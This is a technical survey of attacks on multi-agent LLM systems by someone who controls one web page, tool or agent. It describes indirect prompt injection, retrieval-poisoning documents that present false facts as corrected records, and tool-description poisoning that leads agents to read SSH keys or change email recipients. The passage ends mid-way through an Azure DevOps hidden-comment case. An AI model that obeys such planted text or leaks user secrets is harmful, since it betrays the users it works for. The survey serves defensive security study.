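# Security of multi-agent LLM systems against an attacker who controls one resource

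## Agent pipelines and the attacker who controls one resource

A multi-agent LLM system is software in which several large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, divide a task and pass each other their results. Developers have built such systems for research, programming and finance. Most of these systems have to read material that strangers wrote, such as web pages, shared documents and incoming mail, and some of it may be hostile. The narrowest version of the security problem assumes an attacker who controls only one thing the system can reach, such as a web page, a tool or one of the agents, and has to influence the rest of the system through it.

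### Agents, tools and orchestrators

An agent is a language model that works in several steps and has a role, a context and usually some tools. Its context is all the text the model receives at a given step: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the record of earlier steps and whatever the agent has read so far. A tool is a program that the model calls by writing a request in a fixed format, for instance to search the web or open a file. The program's output is added to the context, and the model then writes its next step. Many applications connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and third parties often own the servers that provide these tools. A retrieval source is anything a tool fetches text from, such as a website, a document store or a mailbox.

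A pipeline is a set of agents arranged so that the output of some becomes the input of others. The orchestrator is the component that decides which agent acts next, and on what. It can be an ordinary program or an agent.

Developers split the work among agents for practical reasons. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search and starts subagents, each with its own context and tools. The subagents search in parallel and send back condensed findings. On the company's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a lone Opus 4 by 90.2%. Such systems use about 15 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as an ordinary chat, and much of the gain may come from that extra use. On a separate web-browsing benchmark, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in results. These are a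 vendor's figures for 2025 models. The condensing matters more for security than the score does, because a lead agent that works from condensed findings judges a web page by a subagent's account of it.

In an example pipeline of five agents, an orchestrator receives the user's requests and directs four others: a web researcher that can search and open pages, a file reader that can open documents on the user's computer, a coder that can write and run code there, and a mail agent that can send email from the user's account. The user asks for a summary of a thread on a public forum. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a very similar situation, in which someone looking for IT advice has a multi-agent system summarise a harmless-looking forum that contains a malicious post.

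### The pipeline as a graph

Triedman and colleagues model a multi-agent system as a directed graph, MAS = (A, C), where A is the set of agents A₁ to Aₙ and C is the set of connections through which one agent can pass content to another. Each such transfer is a hop. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, use a stricter model, a directed acyclic graph, in which no path leads back to its start. The output for a task τ is then the result of applying the agents' functions in sequence, y = (aₙ ∘ … ∘ a₁)(τ). This model suits agents that run in a fixed order, but it fits badly when an orchestrator receives a worker's report and then picks the next step, because those messages run in loops. The general graph is therefore the safer choice for tracing attacks.

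The topology is the pattern of connections between agents. In a fixed order, or round robin, the agents act in a sequence the developer sets in advance. With a central orchestrator, or hub, one agent knows all the others and chooses among them at each step. In a group chat, every agent's messages go to every other agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) writes the hub as the set of links {(orchestrator, aᵢ)} and the group chat as {(aᵢ, aⱼ) : i ≠ j}, and adds a hybrid of the two. *Agents that Matter* (2026) writes the hub with links in both directions. The difference matters for security because the link back to the orchestrator carries a worker's report, along with anything the worker picked up from outside.

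Five agents need four one-way links in a chain, eight around a hub and twenty in a group chat. These counts are minimums, because in the fixed-order and hub systems that Triedman and colleagues examined, each agent also saw a partial history of what the others had done.

The same researchers distinguish data, the content that agents produce and exchange, from metadata such as status reports, error messages and progress updates. For example, a summary of the forum thread is data, while a note that the page failed to load is metadata. The orchestrator may respond to such a note by calling a different agent. Content that exploits these responses can change which agents act and in what order, which is called control-flow hijacking.

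### Why planted text can work as an instruction

Conventional software can keep commands and content apart. A database with parameterised queries receives the command and the user's input separately, so nothing a visitor types into a web form can become a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent separation. The system prompt, the request and any web page reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them.

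Providers do mark the boundaries. Special labels divide the stream into roles, and training teaches the model to rank them: the system prompt above the user's messages, and both above whatever a tool returns. How well the ranking holds is an empirical matter, and Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure it. Take a task s, some data d and a short extra request x, the probe. Run the model g once with the probe in the data and once with the probe among the instructions, and compare:

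sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D is the distance between the two distributions of outputs, and E averages over many such triples. A model that simply concatenated its two inputs would score zero. The score can't be computed exactly, so the researchers checked the outputs for particular words instead. One test asked for the sentiment of a passage that contained a question about the name for a group of crows. If the word "murder" appeared in the output, the model had answered the question instead of classifying the text. None of the models they tested achieved high separation. Those models, including Llama 3, are now outdated, so the definition remains more useful than the scores.

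Later, in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on a model's internal states to detect which role the model assigns to a piece of text. In one test on the open model gpt-oss-20b, they labelled a whole conversation as user text, but passages in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning at 85% and as user text at 2%. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers found the least role confusion to 70% where they found the most.

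*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion with weaker evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the measured distance between instruction text and user text grows from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then shrinks again towards the output. The measurement covers only one small model, and the two sets of text may differ in subject as well as in role. Identifying the roles correctly is also not enough. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes three failures: the reasoning overlooks an instruction, it ranks the instructions wrongly (for example by mistaking where one came from), or it ranks them correctly but the answer doesn't follow the ranking.

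Recent models resist familiar attacks but often fail on less familiar ones. When Ye and colleagues had agents summarise a web page containing a plain planted command, the command succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model but one. When the planted text imitated a more trusted role, the rate rose to between 56 and 70%.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named the resulting attack indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in content that the model is likely to read while working for someone else, rather than addressing the model directly. This content could be a web page that a search will find, code in a public repository, or an email that an assistant will process. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on systems including Bing's GPT-4 chat. The underlying fault can cause errors without an attacker. In an example from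 Zverev and colleagues, an email client built on an older model was instructed only to summarise, but it sent a confirmation because a harmless message in the inbox contained a request for one.

### The confused deputy

An attacker's gains from such an attack depend on what the hijacked component is allowed to do. Computer security has an older name for this part of the problem, the confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

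Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler's inability to separate the authority it got from the user who ran it from the authority it got from the system that had licensed it. His remedy was the capability, a single token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would then use the user's token to write the user's output and its own token to write the statistics.

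An agent that reads a stranger's forum post and can also send the user's mail is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, extends the point to delegation, arguing that every agent that acts for a chain of delegators is a potential confused deputy. Triedman and colleagues add that a chain can disguise where a request came from, because the orchestrator receives it as the report of an honest subagent. David C makes the strongest claim, calling the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler could be fixed, but in David C's view designers can only make confusion less likely in language models and limit the damage. His claim is about the model, not about how much the software around it can prevent, and his own advice relies on fixed, non-LLM limits to what the system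 may do.

### What the attacker has and lacks

*SoK*, a survey by Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), sorts attackers into four starting positions. They ask that every threat model specify the attacker's position, capabilities and persistence, and whom and what the system should protect.

The one-resource attacker controls exactly one source, tool or agent for the whole run. Everything else works as its developers intended. The attacker cannot alter the other agents' model weights or system prompts, or the user's request. Bappy and colleagues note that an attacker who controls a source needs only a single fetchable resource. Triedman and colleagues assume that all agents are benign, whereas the one-resource attacker may control an agent and set its behaviour, but not the behaviour of any other agent.

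Studies differ in how much they assume the attacker knows about the system. He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS*, distinguish a black-box attacker, who knows no more than an ordinary user, from a white-box attacker, who knows everything, with grey-box cases in between. A common grey-box attacker guesses from the system's purpose how the agents divide the work. This is the realistic assumption for an attacker who posts on a forum. An experiment that gives the attacker the full configuration tests a stronger opponent.

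The user is the victim of these attacks, unlike in jailbreaking, where the user tries to extract forbidden output. The attacker may want to cause a false answer, obtain a secret, trigger an action the user never requested, or run up costs.

These attacks are possible only if the attacker's resource can reach a target. We can add the resources to the graph, along with the targets worth protecting: the final answer, secrets and privileged actions. A resource r reaches a target t if there is a directed path r → a₁ → … → aₖ → t. The first arrow means that content from r enters an agent's context, and the last means that an agent can write the answer, read the secret or perform the action. Stealing a secret also requires a path from the agent that read it to something that sends data out. Reachability makes an attack possible but not necessarily likely, since a summary may drop the planted text,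 an agent may refuse, or a permission check may block the last step.

Studies measure how well attacks work in practice by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that meet the study's own criterion of success. The rate can depend heavily on that criterion. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) tested a pipeline of supervisor, researcher, validator and executor by planting false entries in its memory. Without an authorisation check, the attack reached execution in every trial. With the check, it still corrupted the validator's judgement in 100% of trials but caused an unsafe action in 0%. Bappy and colleagues use different criteria for different attacks within one study. They count planted text as successful if it crosses at least two hops unflagged, and an attack on the plan as successful if compliance with the plan drops below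 0.5.

### A source, a tool and an agent compared

| The attacker controls | What the attacker can write | When the system reads it | How much trust it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | The text of a page, post, file or email | Only if a search or request leads there | The lowest: outside content, which should inform and never command |
| One tool | Its description and every result it returns | The description when the agent chooses a tool, the results at each call | Results rank as outside content, but the description helps to decide what the agent does |
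| One agent | Every message it sends, including reports of success or failure | Whenever the orchestrator calls it, or in every round of a group chat | That of a colleague, often without any check |

An attacker has to write a forum post before anyone reads it, but a hostile tool receives the details of each call and can fit its answer to them. A hostile agent also sees the messages that other agents send it. The trust in the last row depends largely on how the system is designed. According to He, Xing and colleagues, most frameworks let agents act on incoming messages without verifying them. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Gets Root* that text one agent delegates to another can arrive labelled as a user's message, which ranks above tool output, wherever the text came from. A forum post is easier to place, however, because anyone can post on a public forum, whereas an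 attacker must first get a hostile tool or agent into the pipeline.

### What each entry point reaches in the example

With the orchestrator at the hub, the shortest paths in the five-agent pipeline are these, in hops between agents:

| Entry point | Alter the summary | Run code | Send email |
|---|---|---|---|
| A post in the forum thread | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The web researcher's page-fetching tool | 1 | 2 | 2 |
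| The web researcher | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The file reader | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The coder | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The mail agent | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| The orchestrator | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The post, the tool and the web researcher are the same number of hops from any given target. Before the first hop, an attacker who controls the post must get an honest model to pass its content on, while one who controls the web researcher can write the message directly. The summary is the easiest target from all three, because reaching it takes one hop and no privileged tool.

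Stealing a private file through the file reader and the mail agent takes four hops from the forum post: up to the orchestrator, down to the file reader, back up to the orchestrator, and down to the mail agent. Going through the coder instead takes only two hops if its code can both open files and use the network.

The table shows what the wiring allows, but a task may use only some of those connections. Summarising a thread requires only the orchestrator and the web researcher. A hostile mail agent may therefore never be called, and an attacker who starts from the forum post must first get the orchestrator to call an agent that the task does not need. In a fixed sequence, the attacker does not face this obstacle because every agent acts whatever the task. If the order is web researcher, file reader, coder, mail agent, the post is two hops from the coder and three from the mail agent. A hostile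 mail agent, which comes last, cannot influence any other agent unless the sequence repeats. In a group chat, the researcher's message is in every other agent's context after one hop.

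## Controlling one retrieval source

In the five-agent example, the forum post is one hop from the user's summary only because the user named the thread and the web researcher will open it. More often, an agent starts from a question and searches for its own sources. The attacker's text must then be retrieved from among everything the search could return, and once retrieved, it competes with the other passages in the results.

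### From the question to the answer

The standard technique for letting a language model answer from outside texts is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe it formally. A store D holds texts T₁ to T_d. One encoder, f_Q, turns the question Q into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and another encoder, f_T, does the same for every text. The retriever scores each text by how similar its embedding is to the question's:

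S(Q, Tᵢ) = Sim( f_Q(Q), f_T(Tᵢ) )

Sim is usually the cosine similarity or the dot product. The retriever ranks the texts by score and passes the top k, written E(Q; D), to the language model with the question and a short instruction to answer from those texts. The answer is LLM(Q, E(Q; D)). In most of the experiments below, k is 5.

The score reflects whether a text is on the subject, not whether it is true or who wrote it. Retrieving only the top k texts also helps the attacker. Even if the store holds millions of texts, a planted one that ranks in the top five reaches the model alongside only four others.

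### The two conditions

In Zou and colleagues' attack, the attacker picks M target questions and a wrong answer Rᵢ for each, then adds N texts per question to the store. If Γ is the set of all planted texts, the attacker tries to maximise

(1/M) Σᵢ 𝕀[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

where 𝕀 equals 1 when the system gives the attacker's answer and 0 when it doesn't. The attacker can neither read the store nor query the language model. In the black-box setting the retriever is out of reach too. In the white-box setting the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when a developer uses a public one.

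Optimising this directly would be expensive and would require access to the model, so the researchers replace it with two conditions on each planted text P:

- Retrieval: P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ), meaning that the retriever places P among the top k.
- Generation: LLM(Q, {P}) = R, meaning that the model gives the attacker's answer when P is its only context.

They call both conditions necessary. The first is, but the second only approximates what the attack needs, because it considers P alone, while in use the model reads P alongside other passages. A text that convinces a model on its own may fail to do so when a true passage appears beside it. In one of the failures they describe, GPT-4 named the right author of a Christmas carol because the retriever had also returned a clean passage about it.

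The conditions can also conflict, since a copy of the question ranks very high but contains no answer. PoisonedRAG therefore builds each text from two parts, P = S ⊕ I, where ⊕ joins them end to end. GPT-4 writes I, a passage of about 30 words that supports the wrong answer, and rewrites it until a model that reads only I gives that answer. This took fewer than three attempts on average. S makes the text rank high. In the black-box setting, S is the target question, and in the white-box setting, an algorithm swaps words in S to bring the text's embedding closer to the question's.

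The researchers planted five texts per question and tested the attack with both parts, then with each part alone. On Natural Questions, a benchmark with answers in Wikipedia, the full black-box attack succeeded for 97% of target questions. With only S, the copy of the question, the planted texts took all five retrieval places, but the attack succeeded for 3%. With only I, the false passage, they took about half the places and the attack succeeded for 69%. On HotpotQA, another Wikipedia benchmark, the attack with only I succeeded for 100%, so a false passage on the right subject can rank well without a copy of the question.

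The full black-box attack also reached 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO, which uses web documents gathered through Bing. The answering model was PaLM 2, and the stores held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. Five texts among millions sounds like very little, but the system retrieved only five, so the attacker usually supplied nearly everything the model read. The researchers also varied how many of the five retrieved texts were planted, which gives a better idea of what a weaker attacker could do:

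| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A lone planted text won about half the time, and these figures assume that the retriever has already selected it.

The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the success rates are out of date, but one test is still relevant to agents. The researchers gave the retriever to a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and searching and writes its own queries. The attack's success rate fell to 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO. Part of the drop may come from the agent's wording, since the planted copy of the user's question no longer matches the query exactly. But when the researchers had GPT-4 paraphrase the questions for an ordinary RAG system,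 the success rate fell by only 6 to 12 points. Wording therefore probably explains less of the drop than the agent's freedom to search again. If an orchestrator rewrites the user's question before passing it to a web-research agent, the rewriting alone should give only the smaller reduction seen with paraphrasing.

The attack also depends on the attacker guessing the question. Across 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, the retriever returned a text planted in the black-box setting for 0.3%, and none of the answers changed.

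### One document instead of five

Planting five texts per question, rather than one, may require five accounts or five websites, but the five texts may also fit on one page. For a test on the whole of English Wikipedia, Zou and colleagues cut each article into passages of 100 words, and in a store built that way a single long page could supply all five. Whether an attacker who controls one resource can do this depends on how the developer divides documents and whether the retriever limits how many passages it takes from each one.

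Later attacks assume the attacker can insert only one document. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) limits the attacker to one text per question. In its attack, CorruptRAG, the text presents the true answer as outdated and the false one as current. One variant uses a fixed template, and the other has a language model rewrite the template so that it reads less like a template. In AuthChain, by Chang, Li and colleagues, the document combines an invented chain of evidence with an appeal to authority.

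*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas in a planted document that presents the accepted answer as outdated. The document gives the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and claims that several institutions endorse the new one. For example, when the question is who played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, the document says that older cast lists name Greg Wise but that newly catalogued contracts corrected the record in favour of Hugh Grant. A language model checks whether the draft produces the wrong answer and may revise it twice. The attacker needs no access to the victim's retriever or model.

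Lu and colleagues ran all these attacks on four small models, from Llama 3 8B to Qwen3 4B, using one document per question. Each range below covers those four models. The first row is Zou and colleagues' own black-box result with PaLM 2.

| Attack | Documents per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, original test | 5 | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| PoisonedRAG | 1 | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
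| CorruptRAG, template | 1 | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 1 | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 1 | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 1 | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

The single-document figures for Natural Questions and HotpotQA overstate the attacker's success. Lu and colleagues indexed only the passages relevant to their 100 questions, between 115 and 127 clean passages for Natural Questions and 200 for HotpotQA, and added 100 planted documents to the same index. On Natural Questions, planted documents, most of them written for other questions, took up almost half of the top five results and left little room for true passages that might have contradicted the attack.

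MS MARCO is the fairer test, because its index held 9,139 clean passages. ToxicRAG and the rewritten CorruptRAG performed almost equally well on it. The results also show that retrieving a planted document does not guarantee a successful attack. Under PoisonedRAG, which copies the question, at least one planted document reached the top five for 88% of questions, but the attack succeeded for at most 43%. Under ToxicRAG, planted documents reached the top five for 66% of questions, and the attack succeeded for 61 to 63%. ToxicRAG seems to have succeeded nearly every time one of its documents reached the model, so its main obstacle was retrieval.

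ToxicRAG's success rate also varied with the retriever. Across four embedding models, with Llama 3 8B answering, it was 68–79% on Natural Questions, 55–70% on HotpotQA and 54–67% on MS MARCO. One of the four was the retriever from the main test. With the same answering model and the same k, ToxicRAG reached 71% on Natural Questions in this comparison but 88% in the main test. This 17-point gap between runs with nominally the same settings is larger than any lead ToxicRAG has over its closest rival, so the ranking of the best attacks is uncertain. The results still support the broader finding that one well-written document can often change a small model's answer. Neither group tested a large model from 2025 or 2026.

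### False facts and planted instructions

All these attacks plant false facts. The documents contain no commands, and the model does what the developer asked when it answers from them. An attacker who planted an indirect prompt injection there could tell the model to do far more than give a wrong answer, such as run code or send mail.

Zou and colleagues compared planted commands with planted false facts. For each question, they planted five texts containing the question and an order to give the attacker's answer. These succeeded for 62% of questions on Natural Questions, 93% on HotpotQA and 71% on MS MARCO, always less often than the false facts. The gap has probably widened since then, because developers train models to resist planted commands. That training does not teach a model to reject a plausible false statement about a film or a company. In the tests by Ye and colleagues described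 earlier, plain commands in a web page almost never worked on recent models.

Bappy and colleagues define a sound boundary between data and instructions as C_data ∩ C_instr = ∅, where C_data is the set of tokens from outside sources and C_instr is the set of instructions from the operator. A system that enforced this boundary perfectly would stop every planted instruction, because a planted instruction works by crossing into C_instr. It would still repeat false facts, because they stay in C_data.

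For the same reason, a filter that looks for commands or for text addressed to an AI will let a ToxicRAG document through. Zou and colleagues also tried two general-purpose filters. One flagged texts to which a language model assigns low probability, but the planted texts read as naturally as clean ones, so catching most of them meant discarding many clean texts too. The other removed exact duplicates, which had no effect because GPT-4 had worded each text differently. Retrieving more texts helped somewhat, but with five planted texts among 50, the black-box attack still succeeded for 41% of questions on HotpotQA.

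Detecting false facts requires checking where a claim comes from and whether independent sources agree. One defence, TrustRAG, clusters the retrieved documents by similarity, since texts written for one purpose tend to resemble each other. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed to evade this clustering. It mixes adversarial passages with harmless ones, leaves out the copied question and alters words so that the embeddings of the planted documents spread apart. TrustRAG still reduced the attack's success, but it discarded so much material that the system became substantially worse at answering questions that depend on retrieval. A single planted document is even harder to detect by clustering, because it has no near-copies. *RevPRAG* (2024) instead looks for signs of a poisoned answer in the model's internal activations.

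Agreement between sources supports a claim only if the sources are independent. Several agents that read the same poisoned page will agree on a wrong answer.

### Live search

In the experiments above, the researchers put the planted documents straight into the index. This matches an attacker who can write to a company wiki, a shared drive or a memory that agents consult later. A developer who searches the live web sets the attacker a longer task, whose chance of success is roughly a product:

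P(success) = P(indexed) × P(ranked and opened | indexed) × P(output changes | opened)

On the open web, a search engine has to find the attacker's page and rank it high enough for whatever query the agent writes. Search engines weigh more than similarity of meaning, including links from other sites, so copying the question into the page is unlikely to be enough. The agent may then open only some of the results. The RAG experiments assume the page has already been found and rank it by similarity within a small or fixed collection, so their success rates can't be read as rates for the open web.

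An attacker can avoid much of this work by writing on a page that already ranks well. For example, a comment on a popular thread benefits from the thread's ranking. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. A developer can inspect a document before adding it to a fixed store, but an attacker can change a live page between the inspection and the agent's visit.

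### Planted instructions on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya et al., 2026) measured how often web pages already contain prompt injections. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of them. The sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. Many matches were tutorials or news about prompt injection, so the researchers sorted the matches by hand, partly in groups. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 285 hosts. These appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million.

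Few of these instructions came from attackers posting on someone else's forum. Site operators had placed 80.6% of them on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that third parties publish on a platform, such as job postings. Comments and other user contributions made up 1.8%, or 220 instructions on 127 pages.

The researchers added targeted searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-facing machines, which brought the total to 15,387. They then sorted the instructions by purpose, and some received more than one label:

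| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the model, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Exposing AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Most of these instructions are part of a dispute between website owners and the companies that scrape their sites. The promotional ones are closest to what this section's attacker would write, because many are meant to influence AI search through demands for praise or a citation. Just over half of the instructions were in HTTP headers, technical data that a server sends ahead of the page, so an agent that receives only the page's text never sees them.

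In 5,200 trials, researchers asked 13 models to summarize web pages with embedded instructions, which the models rarely followed. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. The choice of page-fetching tool can therefore matter, because converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a sentence came from a comment or a hidden field.

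Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions they found try to override the model's task directly, but their method favours such crude instructions because they searched for phrases that do this. They could easily have missed instructions that use less familiar wording or imitate a trusted role, so their count is best read as a minimum.

Google (2026) published a similar study on April 23. The company searched several editions of Common Crawl for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results. It found "a relative increase of 32% in the malicious category", a figure that has been widely repeated. SecurityWeek reported it as a 32% increase in malicious prompt injection "attempts" between November 2025 and February 2026, and SC Media used similar wording. However, the study counted suspicious text in archived web pages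 and recorded no attacks on running systems or agents that obeyed the text.

Google sorted the finds into pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search promotion, attempts to deter AI agents, and two malicious categories (data theft and file destruction). It described the data-theft group as small but gave no counts for any category, so the 32% rise could mean an increase from 25 pages to 33. Editions of the archive vary between two and three billion pages, and Google does not mention adjusting for size in its post. The archive also leaves out most social media. Google found little sophistication, and many of the malicious examples looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

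Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's results with those of the security company Forcepoint. Neither team found a sophisticated coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions they found. Such reuse could equally come from site owners copying a snippet they saw elsewhere.

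These rates describe the web as a whole, but agents do not read pages at random. An attacker who knows which thread or product page an agent will visit needs to control only that page. Both scans searched for instructions, so neither would have counted a ToxicRAG-style document.

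## Controlling one tool or tool server

An attacker who controls a tool has an advantage over one who plants text on a web page. The tool's description is normally in the agent's context before the agent begins work, whereas the agent has to find the planted text.

### From description to result

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent uses tools under MCP, which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The host, which is the application that contains the agent, connects to one or more servers, each offering a set of tools. The servers send the host each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and its parameters (the inputs it accepts). The host puts this into the agent's context, sometimes in the system prompt. To use a tool, the model writes a call containing the tool's name and a value for each parameter. The server then runs the tool and returns the result.

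A mail tool, for example, might have the name "send_email", the description "Sends a message from the user's account", and parameters for the recipient, subject and body. The agent doesn't normally see the tool's code, so it relies on the description. Even an honest description may contain instructions, such as when to use the tool and what to do first. Descriptions come from outside, but the agent has to follow them to use the tool properly, so they are a difficult case for the boundary between data and instructions that Bappy and colleagues define.

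WebMCP, an experimental standard in Google's Chrome browser, extends this arrangement to websites. A site can offer its functions as tools to an agent working in the visitor's browser. As of October 2026, WebMCP was still in an origin trial, a limited public test, and subject to change (Chrome, 2026). If it becomes common, an attacker who controls a website will also control a tool, without having to persuade anyone to install it.

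### Descriptions that work without a call

Tool poisoning, named by the security company Invariant Labs in 2025, is an attack that hides instructions in a tool's description. The agent reads them as rules for using its tools and may then misuse a different, legitimate tool. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the description of a supposed security tool requires the agent to read the user's private SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines, as a check before any file operation. When the user asks for a new file, the agent first reads the key with a legitimate file tool. Because the malicious tool never runs, a log of the agent's actions shows only calls to legitimate tools, and restricting what the malicious tool can do would not have prevented the attack.

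To measure how often this works, Wang and colleagues took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. For each test they added one poisoned description to a system prompt that already listed the honest tools of one server, gave the agent an ordinary request and recorded the calls it wrote. An attack succeeded if the agent called an honest tool to carry out the attacker's action. There were three types of attack:

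| Type of attack | What the agent does if it succeeds | Cases | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit trigger | The user asks for the malicious tool's supposed function, and the agent misuses an honest tool instead | 224 | 36.7% |
| Implicit trigger | The user asks for something else, and the agent misuses an honest tool along the way | 548 | 26.7% |
| Parameter tampering | The agent calls the tool the user needs but changes a value, such as the recipient of an email | 725 | 46.7% |

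Parameter tampering may work best because the agent still does roughly what the user asked, with only one value changed. It can also complete a theft in a single step, for example by changing an email's recipient to the attacker's address.

The average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The 20 "agents" in the study are 16 models, four of which the researchers tested both with and without reasoning. The number of test cases is unclear. The paper gives 1,348, but its counts for the three types add up to 1,497, and *The Model Context Problem*, an article on MCP security, gives 1,312. The article's other main figures match the paper's.

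Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because they are better at following instructions. The models tested both ways, all from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, support this for reasoning but not clearly for size:

| Model | Attack success without reasoning | Attack success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23.7% | 58.5% |
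| Qwen3 235B | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning at least doubled the attack success rate for every model, but the 14B model was safer than the 8B, and the 235B was safer than the 32B. Most failed attacks failed because the agent ignored the planted instruction. A weak model may do this simply because it can't follow a complicated rule, so a failed attack is not necessarily evidence of good security. Agents rarely refused explicitly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in under 3% of cases.

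In another 18.9% of the failures, the agent called the poisoned tool itself. The researchers counted these as failures because such a call is easier to notice. But the call is useful to an attacker who controls that tool, because it delivers whatever information the agent includes in it. Some of the successes are only partial, such as when an agent has read a private key but has not yet sent it to anyone.

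Adding stock phrases to reinforce the planted instructions raised the average success rate by only 2 to 3 points. But against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a tag marking the text as important reduced the success rate of parameter tampering from 47.7% to 6.4%. The model may have learned to recognise the tag as a sign of an attack, while remaining vulnerable to the same instruction without the tag.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't measure how often tool poisoning works on late-2026 models. Ye and colleagues tested newer models, but they planted text in web pages rather than in tool descriptions.

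The benchmark also places the poisoned description and the honest tools in a single agent's context. In the five-agent pipeline, a hostile server might be connected only to the web researcher. Its description could not make the web researcher send an email, because only the mail agent has a mail tool. The planted instruction would have to reach the mail agent through the orchestrator. But if the host gives every agent the descriptions from every server, the mail agent reads the poisoned description directly.

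### Hostile results and honest relays

A tool's results give the attacker a second place to plant commands, and text that works in a result may not work in a description. Wang and colleagues took planted commands from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark of attacks through tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. On Qwen3 8B, the moved commands succeeded in 0.1% of cases with reasoning and in none without it. They suggest that a result is the newest text in the agent's context and seems to require a response, whereas a description is one of many and must specify when the agent should act on it. They tested this on only one small model, but the explanation fits the order of events, since a command in a result can take effect at the agent's next step, while a rule in a description takes effect only when a suitable request arrives.

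A hostile tool can also return false facts, which have the same advantages over planted commands as they do in a poisoned document. It can target them at particular users. For example, a page-fetching tool could return accurate text to a developer testing it but alter one figure when a call contains a particular company's name. An investigator who later opened the original page would find no sign of the change.

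An honest tool can be dangerous too if it passes on what strangers have written. In July 2026 The Hacker News reported a case that the security company Manifold Security had found in Microsoft's official MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service where teams store code and manage projects. A contributor who wants to change a project's code opens a pull request, which includes a written description, and a colleague reviews it. The description can contain an HTML comment, which is invisible on the web page but which the server passes to the agent with the rest of the text. Manifold's demonstration worked as follows:

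1. A contributor to one project opens an ordinary-looking pull request with instructions in a hidden comment.
2. A reviewer asks an agent to review it, and the server returns the full description, including the comment.
3. The agent, using the reviewer's permissions, starts an automated job in a different project.
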